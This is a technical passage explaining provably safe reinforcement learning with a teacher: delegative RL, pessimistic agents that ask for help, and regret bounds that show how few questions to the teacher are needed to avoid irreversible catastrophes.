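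The safety argument assumes that no known state is a failure and that the teacher can recover from the unknown states the agent reaches. A teacher who always flies level may not know how to recover from a steep dive. If $\theta$ is too large, the agent trusts an action stored for a state that only looks similar, and if it is too small, the teacher does nearly all the flying.

### Asking before acting

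The other way to use a teacher is to ask before an action instead of after it. The "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why some such help is necessary. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. Without help, any agent that must choose has at least an even chance of choosing the bad action in one of the two possible systems. If a teacher knows which action is good, the agent can avoid this risk by asking one question.

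Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound for systems that contain such traps and have no resets. At every step the agent can either act or delegate to the teacher. In every state, the teacher only has to avoid actions that destroy long-term value and take a best action with probability greater than some $\epsilon$.

The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both the dynamics and the teacher's policy. At regular intervals it picks one at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action only if every hypothesis it still considers gives the teacher some chance of taking that action in that state. Such an action is safe because the teacher never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the teacher and learns from what the teacher does. It drops hypotheses that become very unlikely,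 with a small risk of dropping the true one.

The agent can end up much better than its teacher, because its regret is measured against the best policy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If we treat $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the length of the run, a run 10,000 times longer has one tenth of the regret and ten times as many delegations.

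The regret bound includes a factor of $N^{3/2}$. With ten hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and the most favourable value for the remaining parameter, a regret below 0.1 requires a run of about 280 billion steps, even if we set the unspecified constant to 1. The theorem also requires the true system and the true description of the teacher to be among the hypotheses.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of candidate models and let the future depend on the entire past. Their agent keeps the models it currently considers most likely, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds $\beta$. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value among those models. Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.16 and 0.04, and $\beta$ is 0.95. The agent keeps the first three. If one policy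 has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in them, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the agent prefers the second because its lowest value is higher.

To decide whether to ask the teacher for help, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the teacher at random according to its beliefs, and computes how well the teacher would do. It lets the teacher choose the action if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the teacher's value in that draw is 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.4 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.15. It always asks if its own worst-case value is zero.

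Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually becomes at least as high as the teacher's and that the probability of asking the teacher goes to zero. They also prove that, for a suitable class of models and a high enough $\beta$, the agent will very probably not be the first to cause a given event that has never happened, even if the designers never thought of it. Once the teacher has caused a crash, however, this result no longer protects against another. The proofs don't give a useful figure for how many times the agent will ask, and in general no computer could carry out the agent's calculation.

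Their agent lets the teacher act instead of asking it to veto dangerous plans. They point out that a teacher may not recognize that a sequence of actions would lead to disaster, even if it would never take those actions itself.

### How few questions are enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid beliefs about the whole system. Their agent never sees its payoffs and learns only from the teacher's actions. They assume instead that what the teacher does in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $x$, and $\pi_T(x)$ is the teacher's action, then

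$$|\mu(x,\pi_T(x))-\mu(x,\pi_T(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for some constant $L$. If $L$ is 0.01 per degree of tilt, copying what the teacher did at a tilt half a degree away adds at most 0.005 to the risk.

This is not enough, because Plaut and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the teacher on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the teacher is perfectly safe. The agent also needs to know that the teacher's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. A class is simple enough if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that the best learner can be forced to make. This is the same requirement as for a mistake-bounded learner, without the polynomial limit.

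Some simple classes fail this test. If the teacher brakes whenever a sensor reading between 0 and 1 exceeds some threshold, an adversary who chooses the readings can force any number of mistakes by always picking readings close to where the threshold might be. For such classes, it is enough that the readings come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. Under either condition, the total regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks the teacher a question go to zero as the run gets longer.

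In the 2025 paper's method, the agent mostly follows a standard learner that would do well if catastrophe were impossible, and it asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The learner keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help limits the harm from each one because the agent acts alone only in situations similar to ones it has seen. The agent must ask often enough to keep its mistakes from doing too much harm, but not so often that it never becomes independent.

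That paper also adds ordinary rewards, in systems with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a teacher who starts in the same state but then chooses its own actions. Many earlier guarantees compare their performance only in the states the agent reaches. By that standard, an agent in Hell in "Heaven or Hell" would count as a success, since no action there is better than any other.

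When the agent and the teacher follow separate paths, an early catastrophe adds to the agent's regret all the reward the teacher would have earned afterwards. Suppose the teacher earns 1 per step for 10,000 steps and the agent otherwise does equally well. A catastrophe at step 100 that ends all reward adds about 9,900 to the regret. If the total regret is at most 100, the probability of such a catastrophe can be at most about 1%. A limit on regret that grows more slowly than the length of the run therefore also limits the chance of an early catastrophe.

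Plaut and colleagues prove such a limit, and show that the number of questions the agent asks also grows more slowly than the number of steps, $T$. For states with $n$ dimensions, the regret bound grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Cutting the bound on average regret by a factor of ten therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension, and $10^{26}$ times as many with the twelve that describe a helicopter's state.
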